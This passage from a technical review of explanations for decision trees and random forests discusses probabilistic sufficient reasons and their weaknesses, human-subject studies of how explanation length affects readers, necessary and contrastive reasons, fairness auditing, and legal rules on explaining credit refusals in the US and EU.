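In the experiments, the sets were clearly shorter than the smallest majoritary reasons at δ = 70%, but as δ rose, the sets grew to the same length.

### Objections and replies

The measured shares above all assume that features are independent and their values equally likely, which is not true of real data. The set {no good circulation, chest pain} has a share of 75% in the heart-disease forest. If 40% of the real patients who match this set are exceptions, its share among patients is only 60%; if hardly any are, it is close to 100%. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that most regions of a forest's input space contain no data, so a share of 95% may mostly describe inputs that never occur.

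*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* leaves correlated features to future work. One option that Bassan and colleagues consider, counting the rows of a dataset, would account for these correlations. But each fixed condition leaves fewer matching rows to count. If 20 rows match, a single row changes the share with the same prediction by five percentage points. If only the instance itself matches, the share is 100% however the model classifies similar inputs.

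These explanations always hold for the instance being explained, but another applicant who meets all the stated conditions may get the opposite decision. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* argues that a heuristic explanation with this fault gives no insight into why the bank declined only one of the two. The same criticism applies to the paper's own probabilistic reasons whenever the share is below 100%, although its method can at least calculate how common the exceptions are.

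The exceptions may also be the inputs closest to the instance. In the earlier example of a classifier with 20 features, {x₁ = 1} has a share above 99.99%, yet changing any one of the other 19 features flips the instance's prediction. The share could badly mislead someone who wants to know how secure a decision is.

Wäldchen and colleagues reply that practical explainers already estimate the effect of random changes to the features they leave out, so they rely on the same idea implicitly. An explicit δ at least makes the standard visible. It also gives the user another number to understand, and small changes to it can affect which explanations qualify. In the example above, {x₃} qualifies at δ = 70% but not at 71%. Defenders see the choice of δ as an advantage because it lets the recipient decide how many exceptions to accept.

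For forests, the sampling method shortens a sufficient reason only by removing features. A program can therefore show the short explanation first and, if the user asks for the full guarantee, add back the features that rule out the exceptions.

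## What human readers can use

Researchers who shorten abductive explanations usually justify it by the limits of the human mind. Izza and colleagues warn that an explanation may exceed what decision makers can take in, and they cite a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, the source of the popular limit of "seven, plus or minus two". Cooper and Amgoud and *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* each make the same argument in one sentence. In *Explanation Groves*, Szepannek counted 80,331 splits in a forest of 500 trees trained on Boston house prices, and approximated the forest with small sets of rules because working memory holds only a few items. None of these papers tests such a limit on people who read explanations.

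### The number seven

Miller brought together two kinds of experiment. In the first, people heard one of several tones and had to identify it. They could reliably tell about six pitches apart and made more mistakes when there were more. In the second, people heard a list of digits, letters or words once and repeated it in order, which most adults can do for about seven items. Neither task involved reading a text or drawing a conclusion from it.

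Miller counted in chunks, which are groups that a person already knows as a unit. Someone who recognises the years 1945 and 1918 hears the digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 1, 9, 1, 8 as two chunks rather than eight separate items. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, whom Szepannek also cites, later concluded that people hold only about four chunks when they cannot group the items or silently repeat them.

A limit taken from memory research would therefore be nearer four than seven. But people who read an explanation have the list in front of them. A rejected applicant can go through "no property", "income below 20,000" and so on, one condition at a time, and look back. Memory matters more when the reader has to combine several conditions, for example to work out which changes would have reversed the decision. Readers might also merge several conditions into one chunk, such as "over 25" and "not over 60" into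 "of working age". Miller's seven does not translate into a maximum number of conditions, and experiments in which people use written explanations are better evidence.

### Reading time and accuracy

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied the explanations they showed people. Participants saw a few facts about an alien, a recommended meal and a list of rules about the alien's tastes, and had to decide whether the meal agreed with the rules. A second version used medicines instead of meals. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452, excluding those who failed the practice questions and one who took too long.

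A year later, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also asked participants to predict a suitable recommendation from the rules and to say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. They recruited 900 people and analysed the responses of 367.

Both studies varied the number of rules, with one rule per line, and the number of foods or medicines that each rule listed. They also varied how often a condition appeared and how many new concepts the explanation defined. A new concept is a made-up label, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers, in seconds:

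| Change to the explanation | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

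Going from 2 lines to 10 added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study, but only 8 or 9 in the second. The effect of length was statistically significant in both versions of the first study and in one version of the second. (The 2019 paper names the meals version in its text, but its table has the much lower p-value for medicines, so one of them probably has the labels swapped.)

In every version, participants took more extra time when an explanation added a new concept than when it added a new line. They were also faster when the explanation spelled out a concept's meaning instead of naming it. Grouping items helps people remember them, but these groups were unfamiliar and participants had to look up each label. Replacing three conditions with a label such as "stable finances" could therefore slow readers down, even though it shortens the list.

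The results for accuracy are less clear. In the first study, accuracy fell as the lists grew, and in the medicine version the fall was significant even after correction for the number of tests. In the second study, no change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations mostly slowed them down. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when people had to hurry. A doctor with a few minutes per patient might therefore make mistakes with explanations that these participants just took longer to use.

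The samples probably also make the explanations look better than they are. The second study excluded 59% of its recruits, most for failing the practice questions. The researchers point out that many were rushing to get paid, but others may have found the task too difficult. People who receive explanations in practice, such as loan applicants, are not screened this way.

Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which people predicted a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer.

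An explanation can also be too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested explanations made of words from film reviews. Their program kept the 10% to 50% of the words that best supported a model's prediction and hid the rest. From these words, 110 online workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative. With 10% of the words, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for words picked at random. Accuracy rose with length and levelled off at about 40% of the text.

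There is no sign that the shortest selections helped, but the results do not prove that they were worse than random words. The published significance test compares how often people guessed each label, not how often they were right. One problem was missing context, as when a selection kept "life-affirming" but not the "not" in front of it.

A full sufficient reason does not have this problem, because no omitted fact can change the prediction. The finding matters more for probabilistic reasons and for explanations shortened with rules mined from data, where an omitted fact such as income may reverse the decision.

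### What people say they prefer

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, asked people to compare explanations of a timetable. A program had scheduled two meetings for four people, and each explanation gave reasons why the program's timetable was better than an alternative. An explanation's length was the number of preferences it used from the people being scheduled. Of 130 recruits, 127 passed the attention checks.

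| Comparison | Participants | Found the shorter one easier | Would give others the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasons or three | 64 | 64% | 64% |
| Two reasons or four | 63 | 81% | 78% |

The researchers predicted that people would prefer shorter explanations and understand them better. Their results support only the prediction about preference, because they did not measure accuracy or reading time. Even a list of four reasons is short for an explanation of a random forest.

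The experiment is nevertheless relevant, because the program shortens an explanation much as one removes unnecessary conditions from a direct reason. Suppose the chosen timetable has a cost of 2, and the alternative has a cost of 2 for one person and 3 for another. The second person's cost is enough to show that the alternative is worse, so the program can leave out the first. People's preference for two reasons therefore gives some support for removing conditions that the guarantee does not need, but we cannot infer from it whether they would give up the guarantee for a shorter list.

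Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, found a preference in the other direction. They worked with a system that draws conclusions about illegal activity at sea and about the weather, and that records every logical step. Three rules simplified these records:

1. Remove purely logical steps and repeated facts.
2. Remove the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion.
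3. Remove background knowledge.

In the main study, 111 people each rated six pairs of explanations, one simpler and one more detailed, on understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust. They usually rated the more detailed explanation higher. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the difference was significant on all five questions at a lenient threshold of 10%.

When the fuller version added only logical steps and repetitions, however, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the shorter version, and 65% of participants said it contained no extra information. People also saw no use in being told that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 when the system predicted a heatwave. But they valued the general rules, and one participant called an explanation of fog without them "disjointed". One of five additional participants with a defence background pointed out that the technical definition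 of illegal fishing need not involve any fish, so the facts made little sense without that definition.

A sufficient reason contains facts but no rules connecting them to the prediction, and shortening it doesn't add any. It may list blocked arteries and chest pain without stating how the forest gets from them to heart disease. In a forest of a hundred trees, the connection is that at least 51 trees vote the same way, which would hardly satisfy the people in this study.

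The two studies are broadly compatible. Rachmut's participants rejected reasons that added little to a decision they already understood, while Blom's wanted information that made a conclusion intelligible. In their review of psychological research, Blom and colleagues describe similar variation. In one series of experiments on alien diseases, people favoured simple explanations until they learned that a more complex one was more probable. In another, people wanted complex explanations for complex events.

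Readers can prefer detailed explanations even when the detail doesn't improve their decisions. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured satisfaction and not whether the explanations improved decisions. Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Bussone and others on decision support for clinicians, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this overreliance but reduced trust.

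### Applying the results to trees and forests

No published experiment appears to have given people sufficient reasons from a decision tree or random forest and measured what they could do with them. The studies above come closest, but with important differences.

At one to four seconds per line, reading the 36 features of an average sonar explanation would take between half a minute and two and a half minutes, but this is a guess because the alien experiments stopped at 10 lines. A reader can skip the rules in a list that do not apply, but has to consider every condition in a sufficient reason. However, each condition is a simple fact about the instance, which the reader can understand without having to interpret "and" and "or".

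A more serious difference is that a list of rules covers every case, while a sufficient reason covers only inputs that meet all its conditions. Greg, the college applicant from an earlier example, has the sufficient reason {exam, earlier application}. A reader could easily infer that he would have been rejected without the earlier application, when in fact his work experience would have got him in. Readers can make this mistake with a reason of any length, and they may even be more likely to make it with two conditions than with twenty.

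Researchers could easily test the effect of length directly by taking explanations with 3, 8 and 20 features from forests trained on the same data and asking participants about new cases. Participants would answer "same prediction", "different prediction" or "cannot tell". Counting wrong answers separately from reading times and ratings would show whether long explanations confuse people or only bore them. Researchers could then use the same cases to compare sufficient reasons with probabilistic and contrastive explanations.

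Until then, the finding that extra lines slow readers down probably carries over, because it held for two subjects and several tasks. The exact number of seconds and any particular limit on length do not carry over.

### The case for necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones. They base this on the form of the explanations and on earlier psychological research, and did not test it on readers. They also use "sufficient reason" in another sense. In their paper, both kinds of reason describe how a decision could have been different:

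- A necessary reason is a part of the instance whose replacement would change the decision, whatever the new values.
- A sufficient reason is a set of new values that would change the decision.

Their comparison therefore does not include the sufficient reasons of trees and forests described so far, which keep a prediction in place.

Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a program that suggests an outing with a friend and chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. On a hot day, {hot} is a necessary reason, because mild or freezing weather would lead to another choice. It covers both alternatives, whereas "mild" and "freezing" need separate sufficient reasons. For the choice of the beach in general, Amgoud and Cooper count one necessary reason and eight sufficient ones. But six of those eight just add the friend's favourite activity to "mild" or "freezing", so removing the unnecessary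 additions leaves two sufficient reasons.

Necessary reasons do not always exist. For example, if the weather is freezing and the friend likes reading, the program suggests the cinema. Changing the temperature, the activity or both could lead to a different suggestion, but none of these changes is certain to.

With yes-or-no features, each feature has only one other value, so this difficulty disappears and the subset-minimal necessary reasons are the contrastive explanations. Darwiche and Ji also call explanations that correspond to contrastive ones "necessary reasons". Lage's experiments give some indirect support for showing people contrastive explanations. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A contrastive explanation saves the reader this work because it shows which changes matter.

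A contrastive explanation can still be long, because overturning a unanimous vote can take many changes. An instance can also have dozens of contrastive explanations, so someone has to choose among them. For Alice, the rejected loan applicant, {ownership} suggests something she could do, while {gender} may give her grounds for a complaint.

### Uses for long reasons

An auditor may not need short explanations. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses abductive explanations to examine unfair decisions. Any subset-minimal explanation is enough for this, and the paper's method does not search for the smallest one.

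If a sufficient reason for a refusal does not mention gender, an auditor knows that changing the applicant's gender alone could not have reversed the refusal. This holds whether the reason has 3 features or 36. If every sufficient reason mentions at least one protected feature, such as gender or ethnicity, some change to the protected features alone would have reversed the refusal. Otherwise the applicant's unprotected features would guarantee the refusal by themselves, and removing unnecessary conditions from them would leave a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

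Alice's only sufficient reason includes her gender, and she would have got the loan as a man. An auditor can discover this without listing all the reasons, using a single solver call that fixes every unprotected feature and searches for a different outcome. Finding proxies takes more judgement, since a postcode or a first name can stand in for ethnicity. Someone has to look at the features in the explanation, which takes more work when the list is long.

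Long reasons are also suitable for automatic checks, because their length matters little to people who read only the result. For example, after a bank retrains its forest, a program can test whether the reasons for earlier refusals still guarantee a refusal.

Developers can use sufficient reasons to find faults. If the encoding includes no domain theory and a patient's record number appears in a sufficient reason, the model's output must depend on that number for at least some inputs. Blom and colleagues suggest that complete records of a system's reasoning may suit the engineers who debug it, although other users cannot easily interpret them. Unlike such a record, a sufficient reason leaves out how the trees reached their votes.

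A doctor instead has to judge whether a prediction makes medical sense for one patient. Using familiar terms in the explanation may then matter as much as keeping it short. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, describe a patient called Abraham who sees an ophthalmologist about blurred vision and expects to hear that he is short-sighted. The ophthalmologist suspects Marfan syndrome. This explanation has only one item, but Abraham has never heard of it.

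Their solution is to work out what follows from the explanation in words the person knows. For Abraham, this gives three facts: his vision is blurred, he is not short-sighted, and the disease is hereditary. This version is longer but more useful to him, since he can now ask about his children. However, other diseases may fit the same three facts, so a guarantee that held for the original explanation may not hold for the translated one.

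Patients and doctors usually cannot verify the guarantee. Coste-Marquis and Marquis call a justification of an explanation a "meta-explanation" and note that, for abductive explanations, it may require a proof too long for anyone to read. A person who receives an explanation from a forest therefore has to trust the program that produced it, even if the explanation has three conditions instead of thirty.

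### Notices to applicants

In the United States, Regulation B governs notices to people who have been refused credit. Its official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is the regulator's judgement, not an experimental result. The commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

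Some sufficient reasons would meet the first condition. They contain an average of 2.2 features in the forest trained on the lending data, but 12.3 in the one trained on the German credit data, three times the suggested four. Accepting 5% of exceptions reduces the 12.3 to 3.2, but then another applicant who matches the whole explanation may get the loan. A lender could also pick four of the twelve features, but a sufficient reason doesn't rank its features, and the four would no longer guarantee the refusal.

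The second condition rules out some of the shortest explanations. When mined rules or other constraints are used, an explanation may omit the income that the decision depends on, or consist entirely of features that the model ignores. Such an explanation can be logically correct but unsuitable for a notice. When a refusal has thousands of sufficient reasons, a lender could also choose one that sounds harmless, and the applicant could not know what the others contain.

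European law sets no numerical limit on the size of an explanation. Coste-Marquis and Marquis quote Recital 71 of the EU's data protection regulation, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation requires in case C-203/22, about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have changed the result.

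A sufficient reason of any length does not provide that information, but a contrastive explanation comes close. Telling an applicant like Alice that owning property would have changed the outcome fits the court's suggestion better than listing everything that guaranteed the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Identifying the "main elements" again requires selecting by importance, which a sufficient reason does not do. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this article from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the article depends.

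A full sufficient reason could still help an applicant who wants to challenge a decision, because each condition in it is a piece of data they can check. If the list includes "no property" and the applicant owns a flat, the guarantee does not apply to their true circumstances, and they have a specific error to report. The lender would then have to run the model again with the correct data, because the refusal might stand for another reason.
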